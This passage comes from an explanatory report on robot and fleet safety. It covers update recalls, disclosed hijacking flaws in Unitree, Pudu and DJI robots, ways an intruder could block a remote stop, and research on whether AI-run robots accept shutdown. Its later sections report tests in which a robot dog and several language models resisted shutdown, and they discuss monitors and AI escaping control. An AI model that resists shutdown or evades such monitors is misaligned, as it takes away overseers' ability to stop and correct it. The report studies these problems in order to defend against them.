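A small trial would also have done little to prevent the smoke incident. The faulty software had been in use since 23 April, so if all 105 vehicles drove every day, they completed about 6,100 vehicle-days before the first incident. At that rate, a trial of 350 vehicle-days would have had about a 6% chance of finding the fault. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single event. But a maker can simulate smoke before the release, without waiting for a real fire. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* reports that NHTSA's administrator has told the industry that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

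Zoox's filing contains no test results for the new software, and a fix can fail, as Waymo's did for closed construction zones. Software also can't repair worn brakes, gearboxes or batteries, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, so some robot recalls will still require inspecting each robot.

Regulation can also block a fleet's updates. On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of equipment it considers a security risk. Under the FCC's existing rules, the listing would have barred even security patches for robots it had already approved. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows such updates until at least 1 January 2029. An American warehouse operator that buys foreign robots to use for ten years doesn't yet know whether it will be able to update them for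 that long.

### Which changes need a new safety assessment

A safety assessment applies to a robot with particular brakes, sensors, speeds and software. If an update changes something the assessment relied on, the maker has to reassess the affected safety functions. Most updates don't require this because the safety controller is separate from the planner. This holds only if a planner update can't alter the controller's program or settings.

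| Change | Effect on safety functions | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New status screen | None | Ordinary tests |
| New route planning, same speed limit | None, if the safety controller enforces the limit | Show that the planner can't interfere with the stop |
| Higher speed limit | Longer stopping distance | Enlarge the scanned area, test the brakes, reassess |
| New scanner firmware | Possibly slower or weaker detection | Test detection and response time again |
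| New safety controller software | Direct | Reassess every function it carries out |

An update that raises a robot's speed limit may also need to increase the distance at which it detects people. The carrier from the earlier examples reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². Raising its top speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s increases its stopping distance from 1.2 to 1.8 metres and its stopping time to 1.35 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.2 metres in that time, so the scanner has to detect people 4 metres away instead of 3. If the maker changes only the speed, the carrier can hit someone even though every component works.

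*Physical AI* warns that changes to perception, scheduling, control logic or an AI model's abilities may invalidate safety assumptions, and recommends retesting the affected functions. It suggests UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates in cars, as a template. The regulation doesn't automatically apply to robots.

An update that changes a robot's perception can make it crash, as happened to two Amazon delivery drones in December 2024. While Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Oregon, one drone cut the power to its six propellers 66 metres above the ground and crashed. Four minutes later, a second one did the same at about 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that faulty readings from the laser sensors made the software treat the drones as already landed. Switching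 off the propellers is safe after a landing, but the drones relied on a sensor whose behaviour had just changed to detect one, and they lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had.

The accounts agree that a software update was at fault but disagree about the weather. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record from the US accident investigators, the NTSB, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Because Amazon was testing the upgrade on its own range, the fault destroyed drones there rather than over people's homes. To save the second drone, Amazon would have had to halt the test and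 land it within four minutes of the first crash.

### Why a retrained model is harder to compare

When engineers edit ordinary code, they can list every line that changed and focus their tests on the parts that use those lines. Retraining an AI model can change millions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell from those numbers which behaviours have changed. The old model's test results therefore don't carry over, even for tasks the retraining was not meant to affect.

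Average scores can hide differences between the old and new models. Suppose the old model interprets 960 of 1,000 test scenes correctly and the new one 970. The new model may have corrected 25 of the old errors and made 15 new ones. If all 15 new errors are in scenes that show a person kneeling beside a rack, the new model is more dangerous despite its better score.

Engineers can find such cases by running both models on the same scenes and examining every scene where the results differ. They also need enough scenes of each kind. If the new model makes no errors on 20 scenes with a kneeling person, its true error rate for such scenes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 scenes without an error.

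Recorded scenes are also limited to what the cameras saw while the old model was driving. If the new model would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what was on the left. The maker has to test that turn in simulation, and then with a few real robots whose scanners and safety controllers don't depend on either model.

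## Can an intruder take over a fleet or block its stop?

An intruder can take over a whole fleet if its robots share a key, an account system or a cloud service that has a weakness. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed they could get into robots they didn't own, including Unitree's legged robots, Pudu's service robots and DJI's robot vacuums. These were demonstrations, with no known injuries in any of the disclosed cases. A local stop that no network message can override protects people near a robot, but it doesn't keep an intruder from halting a fleet that should be working.

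### Why one weakness opens every robot

A digital key is a secret number that proves a command comes from someone with permission to send it. Suppose a maker puts the same key into 10,000 robots, and for each robot there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody extracts it. The chance that at least one person succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and that person can then command all 10,000 robots. If each robot had its own key, the same efforts would open about one robot a year. For a robot that anyone can buy and take apart at home, the risk is probably higher.

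If a cloud service can command every robot in a fleet, an intruder who gets past its checks has the operator's powers over all of them, including the remote stop. An extortionist could shut down a warehouse with the stop command alone.

An intruder can use such a weakness to trigger a common-cause failure. Estimates such as one fleet-wide failure in eleven years don't cover this, because the intruder can choose when it happens, for instance the week before Christmas.

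### The same keys in four models

In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a fault in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models from Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the robots all relied on the same built-in keys, and that someone within radio range could gain complete control of one. The hijacked robot could then take over others nearby. The researchers published a demonstration that only restarts a robot.

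The fault affected every robot of the four models running the software current at the time, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a group of security researchers. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a public database of flaws, humanoids and four-legged robots could share a fault because all of Unitree's models use software derived from the same code.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, then stopped responding. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address this fault. In spring 2025, after a researcher found a flaw in an older robot dog, Unitree said that its newer models were more secure and unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor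 in product* (2025).

In 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a different way into the G1 EDU, a version of one of the humanoids. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that each robot now had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service gave out these keys without checking that the requesting account owned the robot. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread, but tested it on only two robots in one room.

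Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him a reward. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new software for the robots, released on 1 September, blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

### Logged in, but not as the owner

Pudu and DJI had a similar problem. Their cloud services checked that a user had logged in, but not which robots that user was allowed to command, so any logged-in user could command other customers' robots.

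Pudu makes robots that carry food in restaurants and medicine in hospitals. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker (2025) describes being able to send any customer's robot anywhere and change its settings. According to Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking*, Pudu operates more than 100,000 robots in over 1,000 cities, and an attacker could have shut down an entire restaurant fleet.

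Pudu repaired the fault within 17 days of its discovery on 12 August 2025. BobDaHacker accused the company of ignoring warnings until its biggest customers heard about them, but withdrew the accusation on 3 September. The first emails had not reached Pudu's security staff, who began a fix as soon as they saw the report. Pudu has since set up an address for security reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to have one.

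The DJI case began when Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new vacuum with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video from strangers' homes, listen in and see their floor plans.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the fault itself in late January 2026, has fixed it, and has no evidence that anyone misused the data. However, DroneXL (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the fault was fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still accessible. The first patch had not been installed on all the servers. A later DroneXL article (2026) reports that by late February DJI had closed a related flaw that let users view their camera without the security code.

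The vacuum already had several security certificates, including one for the EU's rules on radio equipment. So buyers can't assume that a certified robot's cloud service checks who owns the robot.

A fault in a cloud service exposes every robot at once, but the maker can repair it without involving the owners, as DJI did. A fault in the robot's own software takes longer to fix. In 2026 the robot-arm maker Universal Robots released a patch for a flaw that let anyone with network access to an arm's controller run commands on it. The patch protects only customers who install it, according to TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

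Many published robot flaws may never be fixed. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database that lists 255 of them, and it could confirm fixes for only 127, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes.

### Three ways to block a stop

The simplest way to block a remote stop is to cut the connection that carries it. This fails if the robot needs a regular "heartbeat" signal to keep running, because the robot stops when the signal ends.

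An intruder can also shut out the operator. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, on the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One flaw lets an intruder on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another lets an intruder disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix. A heartbeat may not help, since the robot could still receive valid messages from the intruder.

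The third way is to change the software that carries out the stop. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports Laflamme's warning that someone with full access to a G1, a robot weighing about 40 kg, could disable its collision detection and other safety checks. If he is right, those checks run on a computer that an intruder can reach. A separate safety controller prevents this only if nobody can change its program or settings through the network, for example because it accepts changes only by cable while someone turns a key on the robot.

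### When the supplier holds the switch

A maker that can update a robot remotely can often stop it too. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese maker Yutong could reach one bus's battery and power controls through the mobile network, for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that anyone had done so. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, couldn't receive updates remotely.

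Yutong called remote control technically impossible. It said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they don't affect the systems that control the vehicle, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The two companies disagree partly because Ruter describes what the connection allows, while Yutong describes how it uses the connection. Yutong's promises about its own use wouldn't stop an intruder who stole its access. The test also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, which the company behind the platform has since fixed.

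Ruter runs about 300 Yutong buses, according to *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, an article in the trade publication Nahverkehrs-praxis that is sceptical of the test. If all of the buses are built like the one tested in the mountain, a single supplier could halt them all.

The tested bus has only one connection to the outside, so Ruter can easily isolate it. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. Warehouse operators could put a similar gateway between their robots and the maker. But if the robots get their tasks from the maker's cloud, isolating them stops their work. Holding back updates delays urgent fixes.

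### Five defences and their limits

| Defence | What it achieves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | A stolen key opens one robot | The cloud service accepts that key for other robots or gives out their keys |
| A separate network | An infected office computer can't reach the robots | The attack comes by short-range radio or through the maker's cloud |
| Signed commands | Robots reject forged or altered commands | The intruder controls an account or server that can sign |
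| A local stop | People can halt the robot whatever the network does | Nobody is close enough to use it |
| Logs kept elsewhere | An intruder on the robot can't erase them | The hijacked robot reports false data |

Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from an intrusion only if the service also checks which robot each key is for. Shark's robot vacuums each had their own key, a digital certificate, but a researcher found that he could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. He tested this on two vacuums that he had bought, and Shark had fixed the flaw in its cloud by 20 July 2026.

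A separate network would have helped with the Universal Robots flaw but not with those at Pudu and DJI, where the commands came through the makers' own clouds. IEEE Spectrum reports that Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, recommends putting Unitree's robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switching off their Bluetooth. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes his team's finding that the G1 sends status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. An isolated network would also block that data.

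A signature on a command, like one on an update, doesn't prove that the sender is allowed to give that command. Each command also needs its own number or a time stamp, as heartbeat messages do, or an intruder could record a genuine "resume" and send it again during the next stop.

Of the five, only the local stop protects people directly, and it doesn't protect against spying. An operator needs logs to find out which account stopped the fleet, though logs don't prevent an intrusion. Logs also affect how much a statement like DJI's can be trusted, since a company with poor logs would find no evidence of misuse even if misuse had occurred.

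### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Making a remote stop harder to send also makes it harder to abuse, but the stop may then come too late. If a supervisor needs a minute to get a colleague's approval, a carrier moving at 2 m/s travels up to 120 metres in that time.

Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance per year of gaining control of any given employee's account, and each employee can respond within a minute 60% of the time.

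| Who can send the command | Chance per year that an intruder can send it | Chance that staff can't send it within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 200 employees | 87% | practically zero |
| Any of 5 managers | 5% | 1% |
| Two of 5 managers together | 0.1% | 9% |

None of these rules suits both stopping and restarting, but each command can have its own rule. A false stop usually wastes time, while a false restart can send a robot towards someone kneeling in front of it. The operator can therefore let any of the 200 employees stop the robots but require two managers to restart them. If the managers sometimes take more than a minute, the robots only stand still for longer.

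Separating the right to stop robots from the right to restart them also makes a stop harder to undo. In VDA 5050, the fleet manager can pause robots and end the pause, so an intruder who controls it can undo any pause that staff order. If the safety controller holds the stop until it receives a restart permission that the fleet manager can't issue, that intruder can't end the stop.

False stops remain a problem, because at these rates an intruder gets hold of at least one employee's account in most years. Limiting each account to one hall reduces the damage to 100 robots in a fleet of 1,000 spread evenly over ten halls. The operator also has to be able to block a stolen account quickly, or the intruder can stop the hall again after every restart. The remote command should make a humanoid sit before its power goes off, so that an intruder can't make a whole group fall. The button on the robot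 can still cut the power immediately.

The figures in the table are for intruders who steal accounts one at a time. If all the accounts use the same login service, an intruder who breaks into it could gain both rights. The restart permission should therefore come from a separate system or, after an emergency stop, from a person standing next to the robot.

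## Will a robot run by a general AI model accept being stopped?

A robot run by a general AI model will usually stop when someone tells it to, but nobody can yet guarantee that it always will. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown when it would have kept them from finishing a task. People near such a robot therefore need a way to stop it that works independently of the model. Such a stop can halt the robot, but it can't detect a harmful action that the robot carries out slowly and gently.

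### How a general model moves a robot

General AI models control robots in two main ways. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can split an order such as "clear the table" into steps and choose a ready-made movement for each. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

*CLIFT* (2026) describes a VLA on Unitree's G1 humanoid. The model receives the robot's posture and images from two cameras in its head. It outputs target angles for the arms and hands, and a speed and direction for the legs. A second program, trained by trial and error, turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

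The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after the robot has carried out the old one. If someone says "stop" just after a plan begins, and the word reaches the robot only as a new instruction to the model, the robot carries on for up to 1.6 seconds. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, it travels up to 1.6 metres before it starts to slow down.

A faster model would shorten the delay, but it would still have to interpret the word "stop". It may miss the word in a noisy hall, take it as part of another sentence ("stop at the third shelf"), or weigh it against an earlier order to finish unloading before six o'clock. A safety function needs a known failure rate, and a stop that passes through the model doesn't have one, because it is a request and nobody has established how reliably a model responds to requests. Asking the robot to stop is fine for ending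 a task when nobody is in danger.

### The off-switch game

Whether a robot has any reason to leave its off switch alone depends on its goal and how sure it is of what that goal requires. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

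Suppose a warehouse robot finds unlabelled boxes in an aisle and could take them to the crusher. With a probability of 0.6 they are rubbish, and crushing them is worth +10. With a probability of 0.4 they are a customer's goods, and crushing them is worth −10. The three choices are then worth, on average:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting for a person who never errs:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

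Waiting is best because the person lets the good action go ahead and prevents the bad one. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, in either direction, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If the person errs 40% of the time, this comes to 2, the same as acting at once. If the person errs more often, the robot does better by ignoring them.

The robot's confidence matters just as much.

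| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which ignoring the person pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait for a supervisor whose chance of being wrong is lower than its own. An overconfident robot is dangerous because it underestimates its own chance of being wrong. If it is 99% sure about the boxes but right only 60% of the time, it will ignore a supervisor who errs 5% of the time, although waiting would be worth 5.5 and acting only 2. Weighting harm more heavily gives the robot more reason to wait. If crushing a customer's goods counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than about a third of the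 time, instead of less than 5%.

The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, but they still find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. They also point out that a robot shouldn't obey everyone. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

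*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticises the original analysis for treating the person as irrational and for making unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the game and reaches a similar conclusion, that when the person is fallible, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

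A robot that is uncertain about everything keeps waiting for permission and gets little done. The original game also assumes the robot can learn only from the person. If the robot could learn about the boxes some other way, it might do better by disabling the switch, finding out more and then deciding for itself.

Today's models don't work from an explicit list of values and probabilities, so the game can't predict what a particular robot will do. It mainly gives designers a reason to make models that express doubt accurately. It also assumes that the robot can disable its switch, which designers can prevent.

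### Learning from being stopped

A robot that learns from experience may come to avoid whatever leads people to stop it, even if it has no concept of shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. Outdoor trips therefore average only 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

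That outcome is harmless, but a robot that could reach its own stop button might learn to disable it in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's behaviour, separate from the task. They call a learner "safely interruptible" if it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. Suppose one aisle leads to work worth 10 points, but people stop the robot there half the time, in which case it earns 0. Another aisle leads to work worth 6.

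- **Q-learning** values an aisle by the best thing the robot could do next. The first aisle keeps its value of 10, however often people stop the robot there.
- **Sarsa** values an aisle by what the robot actually does next, including forced stops. The first aisle's value drops to about 5, and the robot starts using the other one.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to base its calculations on the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had stopped it.

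The proof has conditions that a real warehouse can't fully meet. The robot has to keep trying every action in every situation forever. It must also ignore some presses of the button early on to get enough practice, with the chance of obeying rising towards 100%. Ignoring the button is acceptable in a simulation but not near people. The researchers also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a robot's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can be made safely interruptible. Many walking controllers and language models now learn with these methods.

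Fleets add another difficulty because their robots also learn from each other's behaviour. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that interrupting one self-driving car can distort what another car learns about traffic. A maker that trains its robots on records from the whole fleet should mark every stop in those records so the training doesn't treat stops as task failures.

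### Why accepting shutdown is hard to specify

Designers could try to reward the robot for shutting down when asked, but *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) showed why this is harder than it looks. The paper defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job and loses 1 point for interfering with its stop button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button.

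| Reward for shutting down | Leaving the button alone | Preventing the press | Causing the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **9** | 3 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | **15** |

If the reward for being stopped is too low, the robot gains by keeping people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, by getting someone to press it, for instance by behaving dangerously. Only a reward close to the value of the job removes both incentives, and a change in that value can easily bring one back. If the next job is worth 14 points and the reward stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 12 points to the robot and preventing the press is worth 13.

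Even a perfect balance only makes the robot indifferent to being stopped, so it has no reason to repair a broken stop button or report it. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to do one or the other, and they require any new program it creates to obey shutdown commands too. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

They argue that penalising interference doesn't solve the problem either, because the system still gains from finding a form of interference that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider it unwise to build a system that would resist its makers if it could. But they were writing about systems at least as intelligent as people, and they accept that it is easy to program simple machines to shut down.

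Thornley defines the problem more narrowly, as creating an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter working life. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this makes them less useful. In a simple computer game where three extra moves let an agent collect more coins, an agent trained this way takes the extra moves only about half the time. A robot with the same indifference might not recharge even when it needs to in order to finish its work.

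Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard a problem as the theory suggests. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and that a system that cares about people's wishes should take it into account. But his argument concerns catastrophes that threaten humanity, where he thinks a system would resist shutdown only if it had an extreme disregard for people. A warehouse needs much stronger assurance, because a robot that ignores one stop request in 500 can injure someone without such extreme disregard.

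### What models have done in tests

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a robot dog run by a language model prevented its own shutdown after seeing a person press its shutdown button. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made it less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate for the physical robot, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

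More evidence comes from software tests without a robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports experiments in which models learned partway through a series of tasks that they were about to be shut down. According to Thorstad, the tests covered 13 models, and the three most capable resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow shutdown. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. The strongest wording of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

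Schlatter also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message. Robot makers would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt. At worst, a model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. Researchers ran a similar software test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and read its written reasoning. When the model didn't comply at once, it was typically trying to finish its maths problems, as the user had also told it to do. After a simple warning that it should allow shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of trials. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied in all 1,000 trials,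 even when told that a newer model would replace it.

The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they note that the model often suspected it was being tested. In a reply below the article, one critic argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, whatever the model's motive. Developers can forbid it in specific situations, but they can't foresee all of them.

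The reason a robot fails to stop makes no difference to someone standing in front of it, but it does affect the remedy. If the cause is ambiguous instructions, clearer ones will help a lot, though ordinary work constantly produces conflicting instructions. For example, a supervisor may want the lorry empty by six while a technician wants the robot to wait and a passer-by shouts "stop" at somebody else.

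Clear instructions also can't make a model as reliable as a stop circuit. A thousand trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the model fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. At that rate, 1,000 robots each told to stop once a day could still ignore about three requests a day. Showing that a model is as reliable as the stop in the earlier example, which fails once in 8,000 presses, would take about 24,000 consecutive trials without a failure, and the maker would have to repeat them for every new version. The models in these software tests date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

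### A controller that the model can't reach

Engineers can avoid relying on the model to comply by letting a much simpler system override it, an approach called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the robot, with a simple controller that engineers can check thoroughly as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from.

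Take the carrier from the earlier examples, which needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, and suppose that a general model now drives it. A monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. By the next check the carrier will have moved up to 0.2 metres, so the monitor must take over as soon as the free distance drops below

1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 metres

The monitor needs a reliable distance reading, a reliable speed limit and working brakes, but not the reason why the model is driving towards the obstacle. It also has to be much faster than the model. If it checked only once every 1.6 seconds, as often as the VLA on the G1 makes a new plan, the carrier would travel 3.2 metres between checks.

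The model must not be able to change the monitor's program, settings or power supply. Ideally, it also can't read the monitor's internal data, because a model in training could use that data to find gaps, such as a corner that the scanner doesn't cover. Hiding the data is only a partial defence, since a robot that keeps learning can find the same gaps by learning where the monitor never stops it.

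NVIDIA sells hardware built on this principle as part of Halos for Robotics. Its IGX Thor computer runs the AI models and contains a "safety island", a small processor that is physically isolated from the main one and has its own power, clock and connections. Another option is to divide the main processor into two virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. One runs the AI, and the other runs safety functions on QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified products. This separation is weaker than the safety island's because the virtual machines share a processor and the software that divides it.

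The evidence for Halos comes mainly from NVIDIA itself, which says that outside assessors have confirmed compliance with safety standards. It rates the safety island as "capable" of SIL 3, a high grade in the standard IEC 61508. A robot maker can therefore use the island in a safety function of that grade, but including one doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches it. Agility is building IGX Thor and Halos into the system that detects people near its humanoid Digit. Isolation can keep a faulty planner from interfering with that system, but if the system uses AI to recognise people, it can still fail to detect someone crouching behind a box.

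Humanoids also make it harder to keep the backup simple, because they need balance software to stop without falling. The G1's balance software in *CLIFT* was trained with machine learning, so even a stop that bypasses the VLA would depend on a program that engineers can't check line by line.

### Harm at a permitted speed

A separate controller can measure speed, distance and force, but it has no information about what the robot's actions mean. For example, an arm limited to 250 millimetres per second can still move a pan of boiling water one metre in four seconds and tip it over. The table shows which kinds of harm such a controller would stop.

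| What the robot does | Stopped by limits on speed, distance and force? | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Swings an arm at someone | Yes | – |
| Sets down a pallet in front of a fire exit | No | A fixed list of places where it may not unload |
| Tips hot water next to a child | No, if it moves slowly | A ban on handling hot liquids |
| Brings a patient the wrong medicine | No | A separate check of the label |
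| Mixes two cleaning products that give off toxic gas | No | Locked storage |

Designers can add a rule for each case they think of, and a separate computer can enforce some of these rules. But a general robot is useful because it can do things that nobody listed in advance. Adding rules also makes the controller more complex and harder for engineers to check completely. A person can still press the stop button, but only if they are watching and notice the danger.

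Restricting what the robot can do is more dependable. A robot without a gripper can't mix chemicals, and one that can't open doors can't leave a closed room. This makes the robot less useful too, but nobody has to predict what the model will decide.

### How serious is the risk from much more capable AI?

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns of the danger if robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI) become common. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and the paper considers it in robots that move freely, have skilful hands and carry powerful computers. A single software update might then make millions of these robots serve an attacker or an AI system that has escaped human control. The paper's worst case is a coordinated attack on ports, fuel tanks and roads.

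These scenarios are not forecasts from data. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive, and expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. There are still few suitable machines, since most robots sold today are household machines that can do little physical harm. Robots also need charging, so cutting power to the chargers would probably stop most of them within a day.

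Several of the paper's options match the engineering answer. It suggests limiting speed, range of motion and torque in some uses, leaving out abilities a task doesn't require, and giving robots safe-shutdown modes that first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure and only then look for a place to wait. Such limits would make each robot less dangerous, but they would do much less against many robots acting together. A thousand slow carriers can block every gate of a port while each stays within its limits.

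Accepting software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station would protect better against that threat. An attacker could no longer change a whole fleet by radio, and a robot that charges daily would still get urgent fixes within about a day. But the charging stations normally get the updates from a network too, so an intruder in the maker's system could still reach every robot.

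The paper also suggests banning AGI from robot controllers and using narrower AI instead. A ban would be difficult to enforce because there is no agreed definition of AGI, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that companies might follow its wording while evading its purpose. A requirement that no AI model can alter a robot's stop function would be easier to check. An examiner can trace the wires, try to change the settings through the network and press the stop button while the model is running.

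## Who can switch off a robot in a home?

Anyone standing next to a household robot should be able to stop it. But the account holder, a remote operator, the maker and the company that runs the maker's servers may also have some control over it, and each of them can be absent or want something different. In a factory, the employer decides who can control a robot, while in a home the maker largely decides this when it designs the robot and its app.

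| Who | What they can do | If they are absent | If they disagree with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person beside the robot | Press a button, speak to it, push it away | Nobody can stop it by hand | Their stop should always win |
| Account holder | Start and cancel chores, close off rooms, admit a remote operator | Other residents may be unable to change anything | May restart a robot that someone at home has just stopped |
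| Remote operator | See through the cameras and steer | The robot does only what it can do alone | The household should be able to end the session at once |
| Maker | Change the software, remove functions, disable the robot | No updates, and eventually no servers | Can usually overrule everyone else |
| Cloud provider | Keep the maker's servers running or cut them off | Every function that needs the servers stops | The household has no contract with it |

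Disagreements over stopping a robot are most likely to be between members of the household. Suppose a grandfather stops the robot because he has dropped a glass and wants to pick up the pieces. His daughter, at work, gets a message that the chores are unfinished and taps "resume". A warehouse avoids this problem by requiring a reset at the machine. The same rule suits a home, where a robot that someone has stopped in person should stay stopped until someone resets it in person.

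Separations are harder to handle. A former partner who still has the account could watch through the robot's cameras or make it move. Whoever lives with the robot therefore needs a way to remove every account without the old password, but a thief could use the same function. Requiring someone to press a button on the robot and then wait a day would stop most thieves, but the former partner would stay connected for that day unless the button cut the connection immediately.

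### Nobody on duty

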